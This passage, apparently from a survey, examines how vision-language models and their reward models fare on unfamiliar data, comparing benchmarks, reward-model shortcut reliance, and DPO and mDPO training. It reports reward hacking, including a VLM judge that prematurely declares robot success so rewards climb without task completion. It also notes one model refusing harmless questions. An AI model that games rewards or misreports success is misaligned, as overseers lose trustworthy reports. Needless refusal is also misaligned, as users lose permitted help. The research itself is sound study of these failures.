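The ImageNet variants test models on different kinds of pictures from the same categories. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs that a standard classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong, so its difficulty partly reflects that model's weaknesses. ImageNet-R has paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of the objects, and ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, fog and similar damage at five levels of severity. ObjectNet has photographs of household objects taken from unusual angles and in unusual rooms. BREEDS divides ImageNet's categories so that a model trains on some breeds of dog, for example, and then has to recognize other breeds as dogs.

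Benchmarks such as BREEDS and ImageNet-R are scored against ground truth, but a VLM may already be familiar with the kinds of pictures they use. BREEDS works well when researchers train a classifier from scratch. A VLM trained on hundreds of millions of web images has probably seen most dog breeds and plenty of cartoons, so high accuracy could mean that little in the test was new to it. The format is also a problem for generative VLMs. CLIP can choose from a fixed list of categories, but a generative model may write "puppy" where the label is a particular breed, so its score depends partly on how researchers match its words to the labels.

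SCAM tests typographic attacks with photographs of objects beside handwritten stickers that name something else. Each photograph has a copy without the sticker, so researchers can measure how much the text lowers accuracy. Accuracy on the stickered photographs alone would also reflect how well the model recognizes the objects.

NaturalBench pairs two similar images with two questions, and each question has a different answer for each image. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer twice and gets at least one wrong. Random yes/no guessing gets all four answers right about 6% of the time. Because the photographs are ordinary, NaturalBench mainly tests whether a model uses the image, not whether it handles unfamiliar images.

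FRAMES-VQA comes closest to a general test of distribution shift in visual question answering. It treats VQAv2 as the familiar dataset and sorts others into near and far shifts by how much their images and questions differ from VQAv2's. This order depends on the model having been tuned on VQAv2. For a VLM trained on several of the ten datasets, a "far" one may be as familiar as VQAv2.

Some tests use people's responses as the correct answer. *VisAlign* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses 900 images to compare how models and people recognize ten kinds of mammal. Some images show a zebra with adversarial noise, which a model should still call a zebra. Others show a donkey, which is not one of the ten, so the model should decline to choose. For badly blurred or cropped pictures, 134 people labelled each image, and a model does well if its probabilities match the spread of their responses. *VisAlign*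 therefore measures agreement about what people can see, rather than about which of two answers they prefer.

### How often the questions mislead

Most benchmarks contain a fixed share of misleading questions, and that share can determine which model looks best. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) tested open VLMs on yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. It defines a question as misleading if the object is absent but at least two of its usual companions are present. Only 1% to 9% of the questions in the POPE benchmark are misleading by this definition. On test sets where 80% of the questions were misleading, the model with the lowest POPE error had an error rate 3 percentage points higher than the best available model on COCO photographs, and 21 points higher on OpenImages, another large photograph collection.

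Mohammad and Younis predict a model's error from two measurements. With a single misleading cue, such as the surrounding scene, the formula is a straight line:

$$\mathcal{E}_f(d) = \mathcal{E}_f(0) + R_f\,d$$

Model $f$ has error $\mathcal{E}_f(0)$ on ordinary questions, and $d$ is the share of misleading questions. The model's reliance on the cue, $R_f$, is the extra error it makes when the cue points to the wrong answer. Reliance on scene context is measured by erasing an object from a photograph, leaving its companions in place and asking the model whether the object is there. The model's error rate for an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture is then subtracted, so that damage from the editing or a habit of saying yes doesn't count as reliance.

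As a hypothetical example, model A might have 5% error on ordinary questions and a reliance of 40 points, meaning that its error is 40 points higher on misleading questions. Model B might have 10% error on ordinary questions and a reliance of 10 points. A has the lower overall error when fewer than one in six questions are misleading. When 80% are misleading, A's overall error is 37% and B's is 18%.

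In a preregistered test by Mohammad and Younis, choosing models by this formula instead of by ordinary error lowered the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8% on new pictures from OpenImages and Objects365. Contrary to their prediction, it made no clear difference on COCO, because nearly every model already answered most of the misleading questions correctly. The method needs 650 to 1,200 labelled examples per collection to estimate how many questions are misleading, and it has been tested only on whether objects are present, not on their attributes or counts.

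A model's resistance to one cue is also weak evidence that it will resist another. Across 18 models, reliance on scene context was not clearly related to reliance on text pasted into the picture. This supports testing typographic attacks separately from hallucination, even when both tests use yes/no questions.

Preference tuning that lowers $\mathcal{E}_f(0)$ but leaves $R_f$ unchanged would improve a POPE score without making the model harder to mislead. Tuning could also just teach the model to say no. On DASH-B, a collection of web images selected because they make VLMs hallucinate, a model's general tendency to say yes predicted its false yes answers better than its reliance on context did. Measuring both terms of the formula before and after tuning would distinguish these possibilities, but Mohammad and Younis compared only finished models.

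### Where leading models stand

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has the most current results. The benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of them with an image. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants that change details such as the names or layout. Eighteen models answered every question six times, and a judge model compared each answer with a reference.

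The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get a whole family right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. If the model gets question $j$ right in $c_j$ of its six tries, the estimate is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

where $\binom{c_j}{4}$ is the number of ways to pick four correct tries. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 tries at a family has 96% single-try accuracy but a consistency score of only 33%. On this stricter measure the top five averaged 86%. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 91.2% of single tries and scored 63.0% for consistency.

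If mistakes were spread evenly at random, 97% accuracy would give a consistency score of about 61%. The top models scored much higher because their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions. Usually a model made mistakes on only one question in a family and answered the other three correctly every time. A benchmark with only one version of each question would often miss such a failure.

The nine best models were less consistent on families with images (64% to 89%) than on text-only families (83% to 97%). Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to fix them. Switching Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort lowered its score by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3 on vision questions. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these results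 overstate everyday error rates. The close variants also change the input much less than a sketch or a misleading sticker does.

We can't tell from these scores what preference tuning contributed, because the models differ in many other ways and developers rarely release the version from just before preference tuning. The scores also depend heavily on settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% for consistency at low reasoning effort and 67.6% at maximum effort, a larger gap than the one between many rival models. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 4.4 points by refusing to answer some harmless questions.

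Comparing one model before and after training removes many, but not all, of these differences. *StructReward* (2026) reports that a training procedure with several reward components raised a small Qwen3-VL model's average on four reasoning benchmarks from 50.8 to 54.4, but notes that this comparison doesn't show which component caused the gain on each benchmark. Similarly, when a training run combines preference pairs with other changes, a before-and-after comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the preference pairs.

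## Do reward models still judge well on unfamiliar data?

In RLHF, the VLM trains on a reward model's scores, so the reward model has to judge answers that no annotator compared. If it has learned to recognize accurate answers, it should still do so when the photographs, questions or answers come from a new source, but its accuracy should fall if it has learned habits of wording peculiar to its training pairs.

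### Three datasets, three reward models

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on each of three datasets and tested each model on all three. For each model, they took InternVL2-8B, a generative VLM, and replaced the layer that predicts words with one that outputs a score. They froze the image encoder and trained the rest with the Bradley-Terry loss. Within each dataset, no image appeared in both the training and test sets.

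Of the three datasets, only RLHF-V contains human judgements, made by people who corrected a model's answers. For VLFeedback, GPT-4V rated four answers to each instruction. POVID, a dataset by Zhou and colleagues, pairs existing answers with faulty versions that GPT-4V wrote, so nobody compared the two.

The table shows how often each reward model gave the chosen answer the higher score, in percent. Guessing would get 50%.

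| Trained on | Training instructions | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 79,258 | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 16,336 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 5,265 | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on familiar data and 68.1% on shifted data. The POVID model was perfect on its own test set but no better than guessing on RLHF-V.

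The amount of training data explains little of this. Cutting the VLFeedback instructions from 79,258 to 3,000 lowered average accuracy on the other two datasets from 79.3% to 78.8%, still well above the RLHF-V model's 71.3%. The comparison is not quite even, because VLFeedback has four answers per instruction, which can supply several pairs where RLHF-V has one.

### Judging without the picture

Li, Wen and colleagues then removed the images from both training and testing, and scores on familiar data fell by an average of only 1.2 points. Reward models trained with images lost just 2.8 points when tested without them. The text of a familiar pair was therefore nearly always enough to identify the chosen answer. The text-only models did poorly on the other datasets, so the patterns they had found in the wording were largely specific to their training sets.

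POVID shows how such a pattern can arise. When GPT-4V inserted errors into a good answer, it often added descriptive details irrelevant to the question. A reward model can therefore reach 100% accuracy by giving low scores to answers with irrelevant details, without detecting any errors. When Li, Wen and colleagues slightly edited both answers in an example pair, neither the full reward model nor the text-only one scored the correct answer higher.

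Length is a more obvious cue, but its relationship to the chosen answer varies by dataset. The chosen answer is longer in 67.8% of RLHF-V's training pairs but only 31.5% of POVID's. A model that learned from POVID to prefer short answers would do badly on RLHF-V. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the text-only models stayed highly accurate on familiar test sets balanced for length.

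A reward model can also learn to judge answers by who wrote them. Li, Fan and colleagues built a small scorer that reads the internal features of a frozen VLM, and trained one version to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images. It scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, worse than guessing, and in every captioning test it picked captions with more hallucinations. Another version, trained to prefer an image's real caption to one from a different image, reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse on the benchmark than the untrained model. Their main method avoids many of these cues by changing a single fact in a caption, such as making a red fence blue, so the author, style and usually the length stay the same.

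To measure how much a reward model depends on text cues, Li, Wen and colleagues use the text-only model to divide a shifted test set in two. One part contains the pairs it judges correctly and the other the pairs it gets wrong. Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD) is the difference in the full reward model's accuracy between the two parts:

$$\text{SFD} = A_{\text{text-only right}} - A_{\text{text-only wrong}}$$

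Suppose the text-only model judges 60 of 100 pairs correctly. If the full model gets 51 of those 60 right (85%) and 18 of the other 40 (45%), its overall accuracy is 69% and its SFD is 40 points, the gap between 85% and 45%. These figures are invented but close to the real averages. Across the six combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set, SFD averaged 39.5 points and ranged from 14.2 to 57.5.

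SFD probably overstates the dependence on text somewhat, because some pairs are ambiguous or wrongly labelled, and any two models are likely to get those wrong together. Splitting the test set using a second reward model that does receive the images would show how much of the 39.5 points comes from such pairs. Given the image-removal results, they probably don't account for most of it.

### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

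Li, Wen and colleagues also use a text-only model to improve training. They train two copies of the reward model side by side, starting from the same weights and using the same pairs, but only the main copy gets the images.

For each pair, both copies compute their usual Bradley-Terry loss, $\mathcal{L}$ for the main copy and $\mathcal{L}_t$ for the text-only copy. The two losses determine the pair's weight, which Li, Wen and colleagues call the Shortcut-Failure Coefficient (SFC):

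$$\text{SFC} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}$$

The main copy then trains on its own loss multiplied by this weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sa}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{SFC} \cdot \mathcal{L}\big]$$

Each update treats the weight as a fixed number, so training can't reduce the loss by shrinking it. The text-only copy keeps its ordinary loss. It isn't needed after training, so the finished reward model is no slower to use.

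For example, the main copy might give the chosen answer a 61% chance of being preferred in each of two pairs, which is a loss of 0.5. In the first pair, the text-only copy gives that answer a 22% chance, a loss of 1.5, so the weight is 0.75. In the second, the text-only copy gives it a 90% chance, a loss of 0.1, so the weight is 0.17. The first pair, which the text-only copy gets wrong, therefore counts 4.5 times as much in training.

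This raised average accuracy on shifted data from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it on familiar data from 91.4% to 90.2%. SFD fell in all six combinations. Smaller versions of InternVL2 improved less on shifted data. The version with 2 billion parameters gained 6.4 points, and the one with 4 billion gained 6.8.

The reweighted models were trained on the same pairs and labels, but the gap between familiar and shifted data shrank from about 23 points to 12. So roughly half of the original gap came from what the models had learned from their training pairs, not from annotators' incompatible standards.

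### New pictures or new annotators?

These datasets differ in their images and questions, the models that wrote the answers, and the method for choosing the better answer. Li, Wen and colleagues assume that all three aim for faithful and helpful answers, so that one scoring rule could fit them all. If that's wrong, a reward model might fail on a new dataset because the annotators there judged answers by different criteria, and the failure would be weak evidence about its robustness to new images.

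Unfamiliar images are probably not the main problem. POVID takes its instructions from LLaVA's training data, which is also one of VLFeedback's sources. Yet the reward model trained on POVID scored only 60.0% on VLFeedback, while the one trained on VLFeedback scored 89.5% on POVID, slightly better than on its own test set. A difference in images alone probably wouldn't produce such a lopsided result.

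Different goals don't explain the pattern well either. POVID and RLHF-V both mark the answer with fewer errors as better, whereas VLFeedback also rewards helpfulness and ethics. If goals mattered most, POVID and RLHF-V should transfer well to each other, but the POVID model did worst of all on RLHF-V. The clearest difference between the two datasets is how their pairs were made. In POVID, GPT-4V added errors to good answers, while in RLHF-V, people removed errors from bad ones. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from traces of this process in the text. Neither the robustness hypothesis nor the taste hypothesis quite covers this, because a preference for answers without irrelevant details may reflect only how the pairs were made, rather than anyone's taste.

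Differences between annotators could still explain part of the remaining gap, since even a reward model that matched GPT-4V's judgments perfectly would disagree with people fairly often.

Training a reward model to judge accuracy can also leave it unable to predict people's preferences. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, trained reward models from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one dataset at a time. The model trained on RLAIF-V, whose preferences come from another VLM, scored 92.4% on the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench, though the benchmark's overlap with RLAIF-V inflates this figure. It scored 49.2% on the pure preference pairs of Multimodal RewardBench, no better than guessing.

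A cleaner experiment would change one thing at a time. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) did this with text models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. In one test, they kept the same annotators but changed the inputs, training on comparisons of Reddit post summaries and testing on comparisons of news article summaries. In another, they kept the training dataset's questions but used answers from a different model, and had GPT-4 label them using the dataset's original procedure. A version for VLMs could have the same annotators label pairs of answers about new photographs, and new annotators relabel the old pairs.

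### The reward implied by DPO

DPO does not train a separate reward model, but the tuned model can serve as one. Its implicit reward for an answer is $\beta$ times the log-ratio in the DPO loss, so the reward is high when training has made that answer more probable.

Lin and colleagues compared this implicit reward with explicit reward models they trained on the same text preferences, some from people and others from GPT-4. On familiar data the two were about equally good, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On shifted data the explicit model was ahead in over 90%, and the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most.

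One proposed explanation was that the implicit reward is harder to learn because the same model also has to produce good answers. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this on the task of finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. The implicit reward scored the valid route higher in 99.3% of unfamiliar test pairs, although the same model never produced a valid route. A model can therefore learn to judge answers without learning to produce them.

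Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to wording instead. An explicit reward model computes its score from an internal representation $h$ of the whole answer. If training changes only the final scoring layer, one update on a pair changes the score of another answer $\bar{y}$ in proportion to

$$\big\langle h(\bar{y}),\; h(y_w) - h(y_l) \big\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two representations point in the same direction. The score of $\bar{y}$ rises if its representation is closer to the chosen answer's than to the rejected answer's. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so raising the score of "no one is riding the motorcycle" should also raise the score of "the seat is empty".

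The corresponding formula for the implicit reward compares the two answers word by word and multiplies each comparison by a factor that depends on the exact words. The factor is positive when the words match, but can be negative when two different words would both fit in the same place. Making "no one" more probable can then make "nobody" less probable, which lowers the implicit reward of an answer with the same meaning.

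Razin and colleagues ran a small experiment in which the chosen answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models were both perfectly accurate on the original wording. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models stayed perfect, but the implicit ones fell to about 2% accuracy, which means they almost always preferred the wrong answer.

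Lin and colleagues' finding that explicit reward models judge shifted data better than implicit ones does not hold for every kind of shift. With reward models trained on UltraFeedback, a large set of text preferences, Razin and colleagues found that explicit models did better on paraphrased and translated answers, by 66.5% to 60.2%. Implicit models did better on mathematics and code, which were much further from the training data, by 72.0% to 62.1%. Both studies used only text, so how they apply to VLMs is a guess. New photographs with familiar kinds of questions may mostly require new words for the same kinds of answers, which would favour an explicit reward model. An unfamiliar task, such as reading medical scans, might not favour one.

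### Borrowing preferences from text

In *RoVRM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024) trained a visual reward model on additional text, which looks like a strange remedy if text cues are the problem. They did so because image preferences are scarce, and they reasoned that much of what people want from an answer doesn't depend on a picture. Starting from LLaVA-1.5-7B, they trained the model in three phases, first on text preferences from UltraFeedback, then on image preferences from RLAIF-V with a caption in place of each image, and finally with the images themselves.

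Some text preferences may conflict with what a visual task requires. Wang and colleagues therefore kept the text pairs whose effects on the reward model's parameters would be most similar to those of the caption pairs. With this selection, 20,000 text pairs worked better than 40,000.

LLaVA-1.5-7B then wrote eight answers to each question, and the reward model picked the best. On LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 scores the answers, its answers scored 66.7 without selection, 73.6 with a reward model trained only on image preferences, and 82.0 with the three-phase one. Leaving out the text phase lowered the three-phase score to 71.3. After the text and caption phases, 5,000 image pairs were about as useful as 83,000 without those phases. Using no image pairs gave worse results, especially in reinforcement learning.

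RoVRM was tested on ordinary hallucination and helpfulness benchmarks with no deliberate shift in the data, although the "Ro" in its name stands for "robust". The results show that text preferences can make up for scarce image preferences, but not that the reward model would judge unfamiliar images better.

Later work has used much more text. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing an answer. The training data are 400,000 text preferences, then 20,000 pairs with captions, and finally 20,000 with images or videos. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.9% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.6% for one trained only on the multimodal preferences. Without the text stage it scored 68.8%, although removing that stage also removed some supervised training. Without the final stage it scored 72.6%, so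 most of the gain came before any reinforcement learning with images.

This could mean that the models learned general reasoning that also works for pictures, or that the benchmark can be solved largely from the text. Zhang and colleagues have evidence for both. Four of their reward models trained only on text preferences judged answers to short questions about images about as well as models trained on multimodal preferences (83.0% to 85.8%, compared with 79.5% to 84.1%). The underlying VLM could already interpret images, so it may have needed only to learn how to compare answers. But on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, the same text-trained models scored only 57.6% to 62.6%, while those trained on multimodal preferences scored at least 78.4%. Some of that difference comes from overlap between the benchmark and the training data. Even so, text preferences seem to be a poor substitute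 for multimodal ones for teaching a model to detect visual errors in long answers.

### How a reward model's errors reach the tuned VLM

Errors in the scores can have large effects on the VLM. Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus an error, $r_\phi = r + \epsilon$. The best possible model for a given reward multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so for any two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same question,

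$$\frac{\pi_{r_\phi}(y_1)}{\pi_{r_\phi}(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_r(y_1)}{\pi_r(y_2)} \cdot e^{(\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2)/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reward model overrates the wrong answer, "a man is riding", by 0.2 relative to the right answer, "no one is riding", the odds of the wrong answer over the right one are $e^2$, or about 7.4, times what they would be with accurate scores. An error that raises both scores equally has no effect. A larger $\beta$ reduces the effect of scoring errors, but it also reduces how much the VLM learns from accurate scores.

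Training also makes the VLM's answers less like the ones the annotators compared. The reward model then has to score unfamiliar answers, even when the photographs and questions are familiar. If it scores a new kind of answer too highly, training makes the VLM give more answers of that kind. The reward can then keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which researchers call over-optimization.

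In *From Demonstrations to Rewards (2026)*, a VLM judged whether a simulated robot had succeeded in assembling a nut. The VLM often reported success too early, and its rewards rose during training although the robot never completed the task. This judge was a general VLM with a prompt, not one trained on preference pairs, but any learned reward can fail in the same way. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models (2026)* identifies guessing from language while bypassing the image as a main form of reward hacking in VLMs. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning (2026)* measures reward hacking in models with 2 to 32 billion parameters as the gap between the training reward and an oracle's score.

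Picking the best of many answers has the same weakness, even without further training, because the top-scoring answer may be the best one or may have been overrated by mistake. Li, Wen and colleagues had InternVL2-8B write 64 answers to each question, used their reward models to select one, and scored the results with GPT-4o. On MM-Vet, a test of varied visual skills, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 without selection. Selection by the ordinary RLHF-V reward model lowered the score to 39.9, while selection by the reweighted version raised it from 43.4 to 44.5. The ordinary VLFeedback reward model did better, at 49.0, but GPT-4V had labelled its training data, and GPT-4o may share some of GPT-4V's preferences.

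Repeated DPO can pass on errors in the same way when a reward model labels the VLM's new answers for the next round. Lin and colleagues tried this with a small text model and measured its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4. One round of DPO raised the win rate from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9% when an explicit reward model chose the pairs, but only to 11.1% when DPO's implicit reward chose them.

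A better reward model can also improve one measurement while worsening another. When Wang and colleagues used their three-phase reward model for reinforcement learning on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination fell from 37.1% to 23.4%, compared with 29.1% when they used a reward model trained only on image preferences. But coverage also fell, from 50.3% to 48.2%. When the three-phase model only picked the best of eight existing answers, the share with a hallucination fell almost as far, to 23.9%, and coverage rose to 53.2%.

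## Does preference tuning make the model use the image?

Reward models can often identify the chosen answer from its wording alone. DPO trains the VLM on the same kind of pairs, so the VLM may likewise learn to write answers that sound like the chosen ones, whatever the picture shows. One set of experiments suggests that this happens, and another suggests that DPO improves the model's vision.

### Training with the images removed

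Wang, Zhou and colleagues ran the most direct test in *MDPO* (2024). They used DPO to tune two copies of Bunny, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, on the same 10,000 preference pairs, but removed the images for the second copy. The pairs came from an early release of VLFeedback, so GPT-4V had chosen the better answers. On MMHal-Bench, the copy tuned without images scored about as well as the other, or slightly better.

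Bunny's gain from this round of DPO apparently didn't depend on the images. But MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, and its grader can't see the pictures. DPO with images had raised Bunny's average rating only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, so removing the images couldn't have undone much improvement. Preference pairs that produce a large gain might depend more on the images.

In the same paper, LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated in 57% of its MMHal-Bench answers before DPO and 65% after it, but the difference is only about eight answers and could be chance. On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions mentioning an absent object fell from 54.7% to 49.0% after DPO.

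A higher benchmark score is weak evidence of better image use if models can do well on the benchmark without intact images. *From Mirage to Grounding* (2026) describes work by Asadi and colleagues, who found that VLMs often kept performing well on medical, scientific and general benchmarks after the images were removed or corrupted.

### A loss that compares pictures

A little algebra shows how DPO can neglect the image. Split the implicit reward into a part $u$ that depends only on the question and answer, and a part $v$ that also depends on the image. DPO compares two answers about the same image:

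$$r(I,x,y_w) - r(I,x,y_l) = (u_w - u_l) + (v_w - v_l)$$

If the wording reveals which answer was chosen, training can make the first bracket large and leave the second at zero. Once the first bracket reaches 3, the pair's loss is only 0.05, so using the image can barely reduce it further.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues therefore add a loss that keeps the chosen answer fixed and changes the image. Their method, mDPO, pairs each image $I$ with $I'$, a random crop covering less than a fifth of it:

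$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CoPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(I,x,y_w) - r(I',x,y_w)\big)$$

The question and answer are the same on both sides, so $u$ cancels. The loss stays at 0.69 unless the model responds to the image. For the parked motorcycle, the crop might show only a wheel. Training would then raise the probability of "no one is riding" more for the whole photograph than for the crop. DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, so a further term, the anchor, pushes the chosen answer's probability above its level in the reference model.

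The table gives the results in percent. Lower is better except for coverage.

| Model | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | Object HalBench, $\text{CHAIR}_S$ | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | 58 | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| After DPO | 56 | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| After mDPO | 42 | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57 | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
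| After DPO | 65 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| After mDPO | 54 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

Both additions helped, and the image comparison helped more. Bunny's $\text{CHAIR}_S$ rose from 27.0% to 34.3% without the anchor and to 40.3% without the image comparison. It rose to 40.7% when an unrelated image replaced the crop as the wrong picture, probably because unrelated images are too easy to tell apart.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues call the loss of coverage minor, but that seems to understate it for Bunny, which stopped mentioning about one in nine of the objects it had covered before. Some of Bunny's improvement may therefore come from saying less. The LLaVA results support mDPO more strongly. Coverage was 2.7 points lower than with DPO but still slightly higher than in the untuned model, while hallucinations fell substantially.

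The clearest sign that Bunny was using the image came from questions with false premises. Its average rating on them was 0.83 before tuning, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. These twelve questions account for about half of mDPO's overall lead over DPO on MMHal-Bench. But a model that had only become more likely to contradict the user would also do better on them. Bunny's rating on questions about objects' attributes also fell slightly.

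A model could also satisfy the new loss through a shortcut, by making every detailed answer less probable when a picture looks cropped, without checking whether the answer fits. Later papers try to make the comparison harder. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the idea to several negatives. In *PEA-DPO*, Wu, Wang and He (2026) found that VLMs often fail to distinguish an image from a version with the critical part removed, and added visual preferences to DPO to correct this. They report substantially fewer hallucinations on three benchmarks.

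### Better vision after DPO than after SFT

Song and colleagues got a much more favourable result for plain DPO. They joined Qwen2.5 language models to SigLIP2 image encoders and trained every parameter on 3.2 million ordinary instruction examples. They then trained each model further with either SFT on 20,000 chosen answers or DPO on the same answers paired with rejected ones.

With a 3-billion-parameter language model and one of the mid-sized encoders, DPO beat SFT by 4.2 points on questions about text and charts and by 2.4 points on vision-centred questions, such as those about the position of objects. It led by only 0.3 points on knowledge questions, which can rely more on the language model. One would expect this pattern if DPO improved perception.

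To test the encoder separately, Song and colleagues detached it from the language model and trained a simple classifier on its image features. The classifier was up to 1.96 points more accurate on ImageNet photographs with features from the DPO version than with those from the SFT version, at about 50.5% against 48.5%. The DPO features were also better for marking which parts of a picture belong to which object, with a gain of 1.08 points for one CLIP encoder. Because the language model had been removed for these tests, changes to it can't directly explain the differences.

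Maps of the training signal suggest a cause. When a question concerned one part of the picture, DPO's updates to the encoder focused on that part, while SFT's were more scattered. For requests to describe the whole photograph, the two methods' maps looked similar. These maps cover a handful of examples, so they illustrate the explanation more than they test it.

For the ImageNet test, Song and colleagues trained and tested the classifier only on ordinary ImageNet pictures. They did not test it on ImageNet-A, -R or -C, or ObjectNet. Better features for familiar photographs may also help with sketches or damaged images, but this experiment does not show whether they do.

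Their best evidence about image use comes from NaturalBench, which uses paired images and questions. The smallest model got 12.8% of groups right after SFT and 17.8% after DPO, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model got 16.5% and 25.1%. On MME-RealWorld, which uses detailed high-resolution scenes, the smaller model's score rose from 22.1% to 27.2% and the larger one's from 27.2% to 28.4%. The DPO versions therefore seem to use images better than the SFT ones, although neither benchmark has a controlled shift from the training images.

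Song and colleagues also used the procedure to improve image encoders, a method they call PIVOT. They froze a tuned encoder, attached it to a new 1.5-billion-parameter language model and trained the rest of the system on 737,000 examples. With the original SigLIP2 encoder, the new VLM averaged 52.4% on 16 benchmarks. The DPO-tuned encoder raised the average to 55.6%, compared with 53.9% for an encoder 2.5 times its size without DPO tuning.

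Most of that gain did not require preferences. An encoder given the same instruction training followed by SFT reached 54.6%, so DPO added only the last point. When the researchers trained the encoder along with the rest of the new VLM, the whole PIVOT procedure added just 0.7 points.

### Why the results differ

Wang, Zhou and colleagues asked whether DPO needs the images, while Song and colleagues asked whether DPO works better than SFT. Both could be right, because a DPO run without images might also have beaten SFT.

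SFT seems to have done some damage in the second study. On MMLU, an exam without images, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 34.7% after SFT and 46.8% after DPO, a larger difference than on NaturalBench. Song and colleagues suggest that MMLU overlaps with their training topics, but both versions trained on the same questions and chosen answers. SFT also used a learning rate five times that of DPO. The two methods need different rates, but SFT's larger steps could have disturbed more of what the model already knew.

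Long answers explain another part of DPO's lead. Some chosen answers in the preference data contain extended reasoning, which SFT trains the model to imitate. In one test, the researchers kept only examples whose chosen answers had fewer than 60 words and no special reasoning markers. For a 3-billion-parameter model, DPO's lead on text and charts then shrank from 3.3 points to 0.3, as SFT improved and DPO got worse. Its lead on vision-centred questions rose slightly, from 2.2 points to 2.5, so that gain is the more convincing of the two.

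Song and colleagues also ran the opposite test, raising the share of examples with long answers or special markers to 80%. The SFT model's average fell from 62.2% to 53.2%, while the DPO model's held steady. They describe this as training on a new data distribution, but the change was in the form of the training answers, and the test images stayed the same. The result shows that DPO can learn from awkwardly formatted answers without copying their format, which is useful, but it doesn't show robustness to unfamiliar images.

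A trainable encoder is another possible explanation. Song and colleagues updated the whole VLM, whereas Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters (LoRA) and don't specify whether any were in the encoder. A frozen encoder can't learn better features, but preference tuning can still help the language model use the existing ones. Song and colleagues compared an SFT model with Sun and colleagues' RLHF version, which was tuned on human preferences with a frozen encoder. The RLHF version scored 3.2 points higher on text and charts and 1.3 points higher on vision-centred questions. The comparison is loose because RLHF also used extra data and a larger VLM as the reward model.

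Model size explains little of DPO's weak results in the mDPO experiments. Song and colleagues found an advantage for DPO with language models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, a range that includes both models used in those experiments. The number of pairs was not the main obstacle either. Bunny's MMHal-Bench results did not improve steadily as DPO received more pairs. In Song and colleagues' study, DPO averaged 61.0% with 20,000 pairs but 54.7% with 150,000, and its score on text and charts fell from 62.6% to 50.1%. They kept the other training settings fixed and think better settings for long runs might reduce the decline.

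How the pairs were made probably matters more. Song and colleagues took theirs from MMPR, a dataset introduced in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024). For questions with a known answer, a VLM writes several responses, and those that reach the right answer can be paired with those that don't. For open-ended questions, the method cuts a response short and has the VLM finish it without the image. The original is labelled as chosen and the version with the new ending as rejected. No person or judge model picks the better response in either case.

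In some of these pairs, the wording gives few clues about which answer is preferred. In one example, both answers begin by confirming that there are curtains on the window, but one then describes a floral pattern and the other describes white curtains. Nobody could choose between them without the picture. Wang, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4V's ratings of whole answers from different VLMs. Those answers differ much more in length and style, and a model can learn from those differences. MMPR may still contain some clues in the wording, since an ending written without the image could tend to be vaguer.

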